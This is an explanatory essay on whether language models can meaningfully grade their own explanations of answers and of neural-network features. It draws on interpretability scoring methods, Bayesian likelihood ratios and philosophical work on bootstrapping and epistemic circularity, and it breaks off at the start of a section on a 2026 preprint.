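# Can an evaluator reliably grade its own explanations, and when is self-evaluation informative?

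## What does it mean for an evaluator to grade its own explanations?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next. Developers train it on very large amounts of text to set its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network computes. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models further trained for conversation.

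These models also write explanations of their answers, their own behavior, and what goes on inside neural networks. Researchers now commonly use a language model to check the explanations too. Often the grader is the model that wrote the explanation, or a close copy of it, which is what self-grading means here. How informative the grade is depends on details that the term doesn't specify, starting with what the explanation is about.

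### What models explain

In the most familiar case, a model explains an answer it has given. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) gives an example in which Llama2 70B, a chat model, judges whether a résumé suits a senior software post. The model answers no and explains that one answer by adding that the candidate lacks extensive experience.

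A model can also explain its own behavior by predicting what it would do in different circumstances. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions ending in a hint, such as "Hint: A", and asked whether its answer would change without the hint. They built the test so that the answer changed in roughly half the cases, but without special training, the model predicted a change 8.6 percent of the time.

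An explanation can also describe what happens inside the network. To turn input text into output text, the network computes long lists of numbers called activations. A single number in these lists rarely has a meaning people can read. This is because each concept is spread over many neurons (the network's individual units) and each neuron has a part in many concepts, as Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, explains in *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*. But some patterns of activation recur across many texts. Researchers call these patterns features, and a feature "fires" on a token when its pattern is present there. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* reports more than 4,000 features in a layer of 512 neurons, including features for DNA sequences, Hebrew text and legal language. An explanation of a feature is usually a short phrase that describes the text on which it fires.

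### Subject, explainer and grader

Neuronpedia, a public catalog of features, has an entry for feature 476 in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. A later OpenAI model, GPT-3.5-turbo, labeled the feature "legal terms and language related to official documents or regulations". The entry also lists words that the feature makes more probable as the next token, including "lawful", "thereof", "pursuant" and "unlawfully".

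Here the subject of the explanation is the feature in GPT-2 Small. GPT-3.5-turbo, which labeled the feature as firing on legal language, is the explainer. If someone then shows GPT-3.5-turbo that label and asks whether it is right, GPT-3.5-turbo is also the grader of its own explanation.

"The same model" can mean several things. From the closest relation between explainer and grader to the most distant:

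- The same conversation. The question "is that right?" follows directly on the label, and the earlier text influences the reply. Madsen and colleagues insist on a new session for their checks for this reason: in the old one, a model may give the expected result only because an earlier prompt asked for it.
- The same weights in a fresh conversation. The transcript is gone, but everything the model learned in training remains. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave both jobs to OpenAI's GPT-4. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe another method, SASC, in which one helper model summarizes the phrases that most activate a unit and then writes test sentences from its own summary.
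- A fine-tuned copy. Developers continue the training of a copy on some narrower task, such as grading, so its weights drift away from the original's.
- A jointly trained pair. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), one copy of Claude turns an activation into text and a second copy turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for a close match.
- A model of the same family, which usually shares a developer and much of its training with the explainer.
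- An unrelated model from another developer, though it may have learned from much of the same public text.
- A person.

The order is rough, since joint training may well tie two models together more tightly than shared weights do, because each adapts to the other. Still, some biases do seem to weaken as models become less closely related. In *Preference Leakage* (2025), one model generated training data for a "student" model, and a judge model then graded the student's work. The judge's average bias toward its related student was 23.6 percent when the judge had also generated the data, and 19.3 percent when the generator descended from the judge and the student saw the same instructions again. It was 8.9 percent when the judge and generator belonged to the same series, and 2.8 percent when they belonged to the same family but different series. The students produced ordinary answers, so these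 figures don't transfer directly to explanations.

Similarity between the explainer and its *subject* may help, even where similarity between the explainer and the grader is a problem. A model might have privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer of its behavior lacks. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) doubt this in their opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable*. They argue that a model produces its explanation by the same process as any other output, with no view of the process itself. Li and colleagues' results complicate that view. Before training on hint-test questions, Qwen3-8B described the outcome exactly right in 8.9 percent of cases, which fits the doubt. After training, a copy of it reached 83.4 percent, while Llama-3.1-8B, an unrelated model given the same training, reached 58.1 percent in predicting Qwen's answers.

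### Faithfulness and plausibility

A grade also has to measure a specific quality. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two that people easily confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation sounds. Faithfulness is how accurately it describes what produced the output (or, for a feature, what makes the feature fire).

An explanation can sound plausible and still be false. According to Madsen and colleagues, Amazon found in 2018 that its hiring recommendation system counted membership of a women's chess club against a candidate and membership of a chess club in the candidate's favor. Had such a system cited "limited experience" as its reason, the explanation would have sounded plausible but been false. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model can also give a wrong answer and faithfully describe how it got there.

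Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgments of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring its faithfulness. People who need the explanation don't already understand the model, so they can only rate the explanation's plausibility. Testing whether explanations help people do their work better doesn't measure faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with nicer-looking highlights and would perform better, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decides.

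The argument also applies to a model that reads and rates explanations, unless that model has some access to the subject that people lack. It may apply more strongly, because developers train language models to give coherent, helpful replies, which makes their explanations plausible whether or not they are faithful. A grader that goes by how an explanation reads is judging plausibility, which this training improves. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the demand for user-friendly explanations may come at the expense of faithfulness.

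An explanation is simpler than the process it describes and always leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg call for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as all-or-nothing. For example, the explanation "legal language" might be roughly right about feature 476 and still mislead in particular cases.

### Opinion and prediction

One way to grade an explanation is by opinion, where the grader reads it and says how good it is. In *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o received a scoring prompt and the passages on which a feature fires, then rated how interpretable the feature was. Human annotators did the same for 100 features, and on most of them the two ratings differed by less than two points. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but two graders by opinion can agree simply because both find the same things convincing.

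In grading by prediction, the grader uses the explanation to predict something measurable, and the score is how well the prediction matches the measurement. Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 use an explanation of a neuron to predict how strongly it would fire on each token of a text, then compared the predictions with the recorded activations.

Suppose that feature 476 fires only on the set phrases of statutes and contracts, such as "pursuant to", and not when a newspaper reports a trial in ordinary prose. The words in Neuronpedia's entry are compatible with this but don't establish it. The label "legal language" would then be too broad. If we show GPT-3.5-turbo the label and the passages on which the feature fires most strongly, and ask for its opinion of the label, it will probably approve. An unrelated model probably will too, and a lawyer might, because the passages are all legal, so replacing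 the grader wouldn't expose the error.

Suppose GPT-3.5-turbo then uses its label, "legal language", to predict which of ten new passages the feature fires on. The passages are four contract clauses, three trial reports and three recipes, and it picks the contract clauses and trial reports. The recorded activations show that the feature fires on only four of those seven, so three of the ten predictions are wrong. The test exposes the flaw even though the model is grading its own explanation, because the activations come from the subject and any bias toward its own label can't change them.

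It came out because of the trial reports. With six recipes and no trial reports, the same label would have scored ten out of ten. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes this failure. An overly broad explanation covers the passages on which a feature fires but also many others, and a score that mostly rewards coverage won't show that it is too broad. Whatever passages are chosen, a label can also predict when a feature fires without identifying what causes it to fire.

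Li and colleagues' results show that the grading method matters in practice. They scored feature descriptions in two ways. A judge model compared each description with a reference description, and a simulator model used it to predict activations. One simple method borrowed the description of the most similar known feature. Another prompted an untrained Llama model to describe the feature directly and counted the best of five attempts. The borrowed descriptions scored much higher with the judge, at 58.5 against 40.1 out of 100, but lower on prediction, at 33.7 against 36.4. The reference descriptions, which score 100 with the judge by construction, scored only 43.3 on prediction.

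Replacing the grader can have a smaller effect than this. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) scored one set of explanations with both Llama 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two graders' scores had similar distributions on two tests that check only whether an explanation fits a passage or its marked words, though the graders may still have disagreed on individual features. Claude's scores were higher on average on the finer test that Bills and colleagues had used, so the choice of grader can affect scores even when the grading is by prediction.

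### Why models grade themselves, and the worry

The first reason is volume. When OpenAI announced the work of Bills and colleagues, it released explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 and noted that manual inspection does not scale to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Anthropic extracted millions of features from a single layer of Claude 3.0 Sonnet. Spending five minutes on each of a million explanations would take one person about forty years of full-time work.

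Grading explanations also costs more than writing them. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing explanations for a million features at $200. Scoring them with Llama 70B costs an estimated $588 to $676 per 100,000 features, depending on the test, or about thirty times as much per feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a similar imbalance on a small scale, with scoring accounting for $45 of the roughly $50 spent on 540 features.

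These are reasons to use a model as the grader, but it doesn't have to be the same model that wrote the explanations. A team with access to one very strong model will be tempted to use it for both, probably because it wants the best available model in each role. Atkinson and Feucht note that in the experiments of Bills and colleagues, larger models both wrote better explanations and made better predictions from them.

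The mistake that leads an evaluator to write a wrong explanation may also lead it to approve that explanation. Suppose GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the label "legal language" because it associates "thereof" and "pursuant" with law in general. When it grades the label, it applies the same association to the same words and finds that the label fits. Its approval is not independent evidence for the label, because the model would have approved it just as readily whether it was right or wrong.

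Grading by prediction makes this harder, but a subtler version can still occur. The explainer might label a feature "legal language" when the passages it was shown contain only contract phrases. A grader with the same habits might read the label just as narrowly, correctly predict when the feature fires, and give the label a high score. A person who reads the label in its ordinary sense would wrongly expect the feature to fire on a trial report.

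## When is a self-given grade evidence at all?

If a model would have approved an explanation whether or not it was good, its approval is no evidence for that explanation. Most graders probably approve bad explanations somewhat less often than good ones, and the size of that gap determines how strong the evidence from an approval is. We can calculate this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

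### What one grade is worth

Write P(good) for the share of explanations in some collection that are good, and P(grade | good) for the share of the good ones that get a particular grade. "Good" can mean whatever the grade is supposed to measure, such as faithfulness above a set level. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an explanation with that grade is good:

P(good | grade) = P(grade | good) × P(good) ÷ P(grade)

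The same formula holds with "bad" in place of "good". Dividing one version by the other removes P(grade), which appears in both, and leaves a simpler rule about odds:

odds after the grade = odds before the grade × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability of "good" divided by the probability of "bad". The likelihood ratio is P(grade | good) ÷ P(grade | bad), or how many times as often good explanations get this grade as bad ones do. A grade is evidence only to the extent that these two rates differ. If they are equal, the ratio is 1 and the grade doesn't change the odds.

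Suppose that 60 of 100 explanations are good, and that the model that wrote them passes 90 percent of the good ones and 70 percent of the bad ones. It passes 54 good explanations and 28 bad ones, so a pass raises the chance that an explanation is good from 60 percent to only about 66 percent. It fails 6 good explanations and 12 bad ones, so a fail lowers the chance to about 33 percent. If another grader also passed 90 percent of the good explanations but only 20 percent of the bad ones, a pass from that grader would raise the chance to about 87 percent.

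A lenient grader's rejections are more informative than its approvals. When a grader passes 70 percent of bad explanations, the likelihood ratio of a pass can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43, even if the grader passes every good explanation. In the example, a pass would raise the chance that the explanation is good from 60 percent to at most 68 percent. There is no such limit on how strong the evidence from a fail can be. If the grader passed 99 percent of good explanations and still passed 70 percent of bad ones, a fail would lower the chance from 60 percent to about 5 percent. With a harsh grader, approvals are more informative than rejections.

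| Grader (all numbers invented) | Good ones passed | Bad ones passed | Chance of "good" after a pass | Chance of "good" after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 70% | 66% | 33% |
| Stricter | 90% | 20% | 87% | 16% |
| Harsh | 30% | 10% | 82% | 54% |
| Indifferent | 82% | 82% | 60% | 60% |

The lenient grader and the indifferent one each pass 82 of the 100 explanations. Only the lenient grader's passes carry any information, and they carry little, but someone who sees only the grades can't tell the two graders apart. So if a developer announces that a model approved 82 percent of its own explanations, readers can't tell from that figure whether the approvals mean anything. They would need to know from another source which explanations are bad and count how many of those the model passed. Researchers have measured this false acceptance rate for models that check their own answers.

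A self-given grade becomes less informative when the grader is more generous to bad explanations than to good ones. Adding two points to every score out of ten does no harm as long as the scores don't pile up at ten. A nine then means what a seven used to mean, and anyone who knows about the change can subtract the two points.

The formula doesn't depend on who the grader is, so a model's approval of its own explanation could be strong evidence, even where another grader's approval is worthless. But a model will probably pass many of its own bad explanations, because whatever misled it when it wrote them is likely to mislead it again when it grades them.

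A likelihood ratio depends on both the grader and the collection of explanations being graded. If the bad labels for feature 476 in GPT-2 Small were all like "names of fruit", almost any grader would reject them, and its approvals would look very informative. If they were like "legal language", which is only a little too broad, the same grader might approve nearly all of them.

### Asking the same grader again

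One remedy for a weak grade is to ask several times and count the votes. How much this helps depends on how often the votes share the same mistakes. Let ρ be the correlation between any two votes on explanations of the same quality. At ρ = 0, one vote doesn't help predict another, and at ρ = 1 the votes always match. Holding quality fixed matters because two excellent graders will agree most of the time by both being right.

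If each vote has variance σ², the average of n votes has variance σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n. The average of m fully independent votes has variance σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent votes that would be as steady as the n correlated ones:

effective number of votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five votes with a correlation (ρ) of 0.8 count as 5 ÷ 4.2, or about 1.2, independent votes. A hundred votes at the same correlation count as about 1.25, and adding more can't raise the total above 1 ÷ ρ, which is also 1.25.

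If the lenient grader from the example passes an explanation five times and its votes are independent, the chance that the explanation is good rises from 60 percent to 84 percent. But if the grader repeats its first verdict every time on four explanations out of five, and votes afresh each time only on the rest, the correlation between its votes is 0.8. Five passes then raise the chance to only 68 percent, compared with 66 percent for a single pass.

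Even this overstates the value of repetition, because the formula describes only how much the votes scatter, not whether they center on the right answer. If a model associates "pursuant" with law in general, asking it a thousand times whether "legal language" fits will give a very precise estimate of how often it says yes, but the association will still influence every vote.

A second look helps only if it uses information that the first look didn't. This could be new evidence, such as a batch of passages that includes trial reports, or evidence the grader skipped the first time, so a slower reading of the same passages may well help. But if the grader reads the same passages in the same way, the new grade adds little, even in a fresh conversation. Grades from a panel of different models also add less to the extent that the models' errors overlap.

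The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein described the limiting case, in which a man buys several copies of the same newspaper to check that what it says is true. The copies always match, so ρ is 1 and together they count as one vote, however many he buys.

### Checking a source against itself

A reader can make a version of this mistake with a single copy of a newspaper. Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, discusses an example by the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg. Starla knows that the *Times* is reliable. She reads the first sentence in today's paper, believes it because it is in the paper, and notes that the paper got it right. She then becomes very slightly more confident that the next sentence is true.

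Weisberg and Cohen agree that she isn't entitled to even this slight gain. Cohen imagines someone else who knows that the *Times* is reliable but doesn't open it. This person names the first sentence "Bill" and reasons that Bill is probably true, since the *Times* is reliable. That gives no reason to be more confident in the sentence after Bill. Starla knows only one more thing, which sentence Bill is, and that has no bearing on how accurate the paper is.

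Starla began with good reason to trust her source. Roxanne, a driver in a well-known example that Jonathan Vogel published in 2000, has no such reason. She has never checked whether her car's fuel gauge works, although it does. In Titelbaum's retelling in *Tell Me You Love Me*, she sees that the gauge reads "F" and concludes that the tank is full. She then concludes that the reading matches the contents of the tank. She does this day after day with different readings, and of course she finds a match every time. Finally, she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

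Philosophers call this bootstrapping. It looks absurd, yet each of Roxanne's steps is hard to fault on some respectable theories of knowledge. Vogel was criticizing reliabilism, which Titelbaum states as the view that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process formed it. On this view, Roxanne's beliefs about the tank are justified because the gauge is reliable, and her beliefs about the reading are justified because her eyesight is reliable. She can then deduce that the two match. The problem arises even without generalizing from many days to a rule. Titelbaum changes the story so that Roxanne knows in advance that the gauge is either always right or always wrong. Then a single reading is enough for her to "prove" that it is always right.

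Cohen showed that the problem reaches well beyond reliabilism. Suppose how things look gives a person some justification for believing they are that way, even without prior evidence that his eyes work. He tests his color vision by having someone hold up colored cards. When a card looks red, he concludes that it is red and counts a success. He does the same for the other colors, and after enough cards he declares his color vision reliable. Wright (2011) notes in *Frictional Coherentism* that philosophers now most often mean this reasoning when they refer to "the problem of easy knowledge".

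In an example from a 2005 paper by Cohen, quoted in *The Problem of Easy Knowledge*, a boy asks his father how he knows that a table is red and not white with red lights shining on it. Without appealing to any track record, the father replies that the table looks red, so it is red, so it isn't white with red lights shining on it. The likelihood ratio shows the fault in this reasoning. A white table under red lights would also look red, so the table's look can't be evidence against red lights.

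### A test has to be able to fail

Titelbaum is not satisfied with two complaints about Roxanne. The obvious one is that she never checked the gauge independently, for example with a dipstick. He finds this too vague, because writers on the subject say very little about what makes a check independent. The other is that she used the gauge to establish its own reliability. But much of what people know about how far to trust their eyes also comes from earlier uses of their eyes, so this kind of circularity may not always be a fault.

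His own diagnosis is that Roxanne risked nothing. If an investigation can't undermine a conclusion, he argues, it can't support it either. He calls an investigation of this sort "no-lose" and defines it exactly. Someone plans to investigate a claim between now and a particular later time, and:

- the claim is not justified for her now;
- she knows now that its denial won't be justified for her at the later time;
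- she knows now that if the claim is true, it will be justified for her at the later time.

Titelbaum holds that a correct theory of justification can't allow an investigation that meets all three conditions. Roxanne's investigation meets them if bootstrapping works. She doesn't know what the gauge will read tomorrow, but she knows she will record a match whatever it reads.

Titelbaum illustrates the point with a story about a king of England who hears from an unreliable source that a visiting jester named Giacomo is a ladies' man. The king orders Giacomo, on pain of death, to entertain the court with tales of his conquests. Giacomo must tell true tales if the rumor is true and invent convincing ones if it is false. Some of the visiting nobles know the truth and would gladly expose him. Giacomo tells tales all evening, and they all happen to be true. Titelbaum thinks it absurd that the king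 should now have justification for believing the rumor, since he had ordered favorable evidence.

The definition uses justification rather than probabilities, but Bayes' rule leads to a similar requirement. A pass can raise the probability that an explanation is good only if a fail was possible and would have lowered it. This is because the probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely that result is, always average to the starting probability. In the invented example, a pass raised the probability from 60 percent to 66 percent, and a fail lowered it to 33 percent. The lenient grader passes 82 percent of explanations and fails 18 percent, so the weighted average is still 60 percent. The king was certain to hear tales of seduction whether or not the rumor was true, so hearing them should not change his opinion of it.

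A test that is bound to succeed may still be a good one, as long as the investigator couldn't have ruled out an unfavorable result in advance. Titelbaum gives the example of someone about to drill for oil at a spot where there is oil. The drilling is bound to find it, but for all the driller knows, the hole will be dry. Similarly, a model that approves ten out of ten of its explanations may have passed a real test, but the score alone doesn't show whether it did.

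Vogel had considered a diagnosis like Titelbaum's and doubted it. He pointed out that the process by which a person knows that she is conscious is surely reliable, yet it could never lead her to conclude that she isn't. Titelbaum replies that a no-lose investigation has to start without justification for its conclusion, and this person never lacks justification for believing that she is conscious. Roxanne, by contrast, starts with no justification for trusting her gauge and claims to have acquired some. The reply seems right, and it sensibly narrows the requirement. A test can give a belief new support only if it could have gone against that belief, but people may know some things without ever having run such a test.

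Many tests can detect some kinds of error but not others. Cohen concedes that the man with the colored cards learns a little, because the colors could have flickered or changed while he was looking, and they didn't. But if red things had always looked green to him, the test would have gone just as smoothly. So the cards give him some evidence against unstable color vision but none against a consistent mistake. The likelihood ratio also depends on the kind of error, since it compares the good case with a particular kind of bad one. In self-grading, a model that applies the same wrong association every time is making a consistent mistake. Asking whether it still agrees with itself would expose an explanation it had more or less guessed at, but not one it reliably gets wrong.

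### Why some trust is unavoidable

If checking a source against itself were always worthless, people would have no grounds for trusting their own senses. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, supposes that someone looks out of the kitchen window and believes there is a goldfinch outside. The natural way to check is to have another person look, but that also relies on eyesight. Cameras and other instruments don't avoid this, because someone still has to look at the photographs or read the output. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, an argument is epistemically circular if it defends the reliability of a source of belief with premises that rest on that source.

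Alston distinguishes this from ordinary circular argument, in which the conclusion is already one of the premises. Suppose someone checks a large sample of beliefs based on perception, finds that 97 percent were true, and concludes that perception is reliable. That conclusion is not one of her premises. She takes it for granted only in practice, by believing what she sees when she checks.

Alston argues that such an argument can justify its conclusion. He assumes that a belief based on how things look is justified if there is no strong reason to doubt it, even if the believer has no prior justification for thinking that perception is reliable. The premises can then be justified before the conclusion is, and can in turn justify it. Alston replies to anyone who requires that prior justification that the demand has no natural end. If how a thing looks can justify a belief only when the believer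 also has justification for trusting looks, then trusting that combination should need a further justification, and so on. At some point a condition has to be enough just by holding, and Alston sees no reason why the first one can't be.

Alston's checks are circular, since they rely on the same source as the beliefs they test, but unlike Roxanne's, they can fail. A second person who looks out of the window may see no goldfinch, and in the imagined sample, 3 percent of the beliefs turned out to be false. Roxanne compares a reading with a belief she copied from that same reading, so the two can't disagree. Likewise, if a model reads its own explanations afresh and sometimes rejects them, self-grading alone doesn't make its grades worthless. Their value depends on how often the model rejects explanations that really are bad.

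Alston grants that a circular argument can't rationally persuade anyone who truly doubts the source, because that person won't accept the premises. It can only help someone who already relies on the source in practice and wonders whether there are good reasons to. He also concludes that no belief can have what he calls full reflective justification, in which a person shows by argument that every premise she has used is justified too. Anyone who attempts this soon has to use the source's reliability as a premise in an argument for that reliability. But Alston also concludes that many beliefs can be justified without meeting this standard. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* argues that his position has more serious drawbacks than even he thought.

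Rejecting bootstrapping also creates problems. Titelbaum reports an argument by James Van Cleve that any theory that rules out bootstrapping leads to skepticism, the view that people know nothing or next to nothing. Titelbaum says he could consider tolerating bootstrapping to avoid that, but he finds no-lose investigations much harder to accept. He lists ways to avoid them without becoming a skeptic, each with a drawback. A theory can deny that whatever follows from justified beliefs is itself justified, so that Roxanne's simple inference doesn't justify her conclusion. It can hold, as Wright does, that people are entitled to rely on a few fundamental processes such as perception without any evidence, so they never have to test those processes to justify relying on them. Or it can hold that a person who lacks justification for a belief always has justification for believing that she lacks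 it. An investigation's failure to produce justification would then give her a reason for doubt. Reliabilists tend to reject this last option, because on their view a person may be unable to tell whether a process is reliable. Titelbaum also admits that he hasn't proved the list complete, and that bootstrapping may have other faults.

Cohen instead thinks that no step in the color-card reasoning is mistaken, but that the reasoning adds nothing. Before seeing any cards, anyone who can reason from "it looks red" to "it is red" can suppose that a card looks red, infer that it is red, and conclude that if the card looks red, it is red. So before the test, the man already had all the justification for trusting his color vision that he has after it. This implies that he has some justification, without any investigation, for a claim about how the world happens to be. Cohen calls this surprising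 at best, but he argues that every theory that isn't skeptical has the same problem.

Others have tried to forbid bootstrapping outright. Vogel proposed that applying a rule can never justify the belief that the same rule is reliable. Cohen objects that the ban, as Vogel words it, also covers every belief that supports the conclusion, so it would rule out even the man's belief that the first card is red. Weisberg proposed banning a broader pattern of reasoning, in which someone draws a conclusion from an intermediate step even though the original evidence doesn't support that conclusion. In *Proper bootstrapping* (2013), Douven and Kelp argue that a blanket ban on such reasoning is unwarranted and that fairly modest restrictions are enough to block the bad cases. *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem* (2012) argues that requiring prior knowledge that a source is reliable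 makes knowing things too intellectual an achievement, but that reliabilists avoid this problem only by accepting bootstrapping as harmless.

The claim that some trust is unavoidable is persuasive only for some sources, such as perception and memory. Alston calls a source basic if any otherwise convincing argument for its reliability has to rely on that source. A fuel gauge isn't basic, because Roxanne can check it with a dipstick. She has to trust her eyes to read the dipstick, but they aren't biased toward agreeing with the gauge. A language model that grades its own explanations of a network's features isn't basic either, because researchers can record when a feature fires and compare the record with what the explanation predicts. They still have to trust the recording and their reading of it, but they don't have to rely on the model's judgment of its own explanation.

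## How are explanations of a network's internal features scored, and what does the score show?

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a way to compare an explanation with recorded activations, and most later tests are versions of it that need less compute. The grader can't change the recorded activations, but an explanation can still score high for reasons unrelated to whether it is right.

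### Predicting activations token by token

The original subjects were neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. GPT-4 was both explainer and grader. The procedure had four steps for each neuron:

1. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and, as Atkinson and Feucht describe, kept the 20 on which the neuron fired most strongly.
2. They showed GPT-4 these texts with the activation on each token, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what the neuron fires on.
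3. They gave GPT-4 the explanation and some test texts without the activations. GPT-4 predicted the activation on every token, on a scale from 0 to 10. This step is called simulation.
4. A program calculated the correlation between the predicted and recorded activations, and this was the explanation's score.

Write *a* for the recorded activation on a token, *p* for the predicted one, and ā and p̄ for their averages. The score is

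r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) ÷ √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

where each sum runs over all the tokens in all the test texts. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the recorded activations, and 0 means that there is no such relationship. Doubling every prediction, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the score unchanged.

Suppose again that feature 476 fires only on the set phrases of statutes and contracts. The test consists of three tokens from a contract and three from a newspaper's trial report, and the grader predicts activations from two different labels:

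| Invented activations | pursuant | to | clause | the | jury | heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "legal language" | 8 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Predicted from "set phrases in contracts" | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For "legal language", the average recorded activation is 2 and the average predicted activation is 4. The numerator is 24 and the denominator is √(56 × 48), or about 51.8, so the score is 0.46. The narrower label scores 60 ÷ √(56 × 72), or 0.94. If the last three tokens came from a recipe instead, the grader would predict no activation on them from either label, and the same "legal language" label would score 0.68 because the test would be easier.

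OpenAI reported that the vast majority of GPT-4's explanations scored poorly, though more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had an explanation scoring at least 0.8. In one layer that the researchers studied more closely, the average score was 0.147.

### Cheaper tests with yes-or-no answers

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the grader has to make a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues argue that most of these predictions are unnecessary. The features they study come from a sparse autoencoder, a small second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features. Each feature is inactive on almost all text, so an explanation mainly has to be right about whether the feature is active at all.

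In their detection test, the grader reads whole passages and judges which ones the feature fires on. In their fuzzing test, some of the tokens in each passage are marked, and the grader judges whether the marks are in the right places. EleutherAI, the research organization where most of the team works, described an early version of fuzzing in 2024. That version used 70 passages for each feature, spread evenly from weak to strong activation. Fifty had the correct tokens marked, and the other 20 had marks on random tokens where the feature didn't fire.

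The usual score for both tests is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of "yes" items answered yes + share of "no" items answered no)

A grader that guesses scores 0.5 on average. In the earlier example with ten passages, GPT-3.5-turbo was given the explanation "legal language". It correctly picked all four contract clauses and rejected the three recipes, but it wrongly picked the three trial reports. Its balanced accuracy is ½ × (4/4 + 3/6), or 0.75.

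A score of 0.75 is typical for a published explanation. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* reports median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, and concludes that most of the explanations are faithful. That seems too generous, because a label can score 0.75 and still be wrong about every trial report. The score also doesn't distinguish between kinds of mistakes. A grader scores 0.75 if it picks half of the passages on which the feature fires and no others, but also if it picks three-quarters of them and a quarter of the rest. According to Paulo and colleagues, fewer than 0.01 percent of relevant contexts activate a typical feature. Given 10,000 ordinary passages, the second grader would therefore pick about 2,500, although the feature fires on only about one.

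EleutherAI illustrates the two kinds of mistake with a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. Simulation tends not to penalize the broad explanation, because a grader that predicts activity on every "stop" can still achieve a high correlation. Detection tests for overly broad explanations by including passages on which the feature does not fire, but passages picked at random rarely contain "stop". EleutherAI acknowledges that random passages are a weak test of whether an explanation is precise enough, and tried using harder passages from similar features instead.

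The two tests can also usefully disagree. An explanation that names the right tokens but not the context they must appear in can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. But fuzzing may be too hard for some graders. EleutherAI's researchers looked at individual features and found that the grader was very bad at spotting wrongly placed marks.

The scores agree to some extent with human judgment. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate on a four-point scale how well 81 explanations fitted particular passages. The rank correlation between the scores and the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, where 1 means that both rank the explanations in the same order.

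### When the explainer is also the grader

A model that grades explanations by opinion can favor its own by approving them. In detection, this bias doesn't help, because the grader has to say which passages the feature fires on. If it answers yes for every passage, it is right on all those where the feature fires and wrong on all the others, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this argument to defend a self-grading setup in *DECODE*, a tool that helps researchers find bad explanations. They tried it on 16,384 features of Google's Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each explained every feature, and Llama then graded all the explanations, including its own. The team concedes that this might introduce self-preference, a grader's tendency to score its own output higher than its quality warrants. But they argue that their tests reduce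 the risk because the grader performs classification tasks instead of making open-ended judgments of quality.

The defense works against leniency, but a grader that shares the explainer's tendencies may still interpret a vague label as narrowly as the explainer did. Suppose feature 476 responds mainly to contracts and Llama labels it "formal obligations." If Llama then applied the label mostly to contracts, it would get a high score, while GPT-4o mini might also apply it to wedding vows and military orders and score lower. Both graders are checked against the same recorded activations, so Llama's score is real, but it shows only that Llama can recover the pattern from those words.

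DECODE's design can't show how often this happens, because it has three explainers but only one language model as grader. If Llama's explanations score highest, they may be the best, or Llama may be the best at reading them. The explainers also didn't all see the same examples, which could affect the scores. A second grader would help. For example, if Llama's explanations beat GPT-4o mini's by 0.06 when Llama grades but by only 0.01 when GPT-4o mini grades, the 0.05 difference would suggest that at least one of the models does better with its own explanations than with the other's.

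The little evidence available suggests that the effect is modest in these tests. In the main setup of Paulo and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B wrote the explanations, yet the scores from Claude 3.5 Sonnet were similar to Llama's or higher. If Llama had relied heavily on private associations with its own wording, it should have had an advantage over Claude. Bills and colleagues worried about a more extreme problem, where explanations predict a neuron's activity in a way that people can't follow, but they found that people preferred the explanations with higher scores. Neither result rules out an advantage for particular explanations, and training an explainer and grader together could make the problem worse.

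### A high score without the explanation

A grader might also get the answers right without using the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026), a single-author preprint, examines the results of 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia. The runs cover 500 randomly chosen features from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, the same layer as feature 476.

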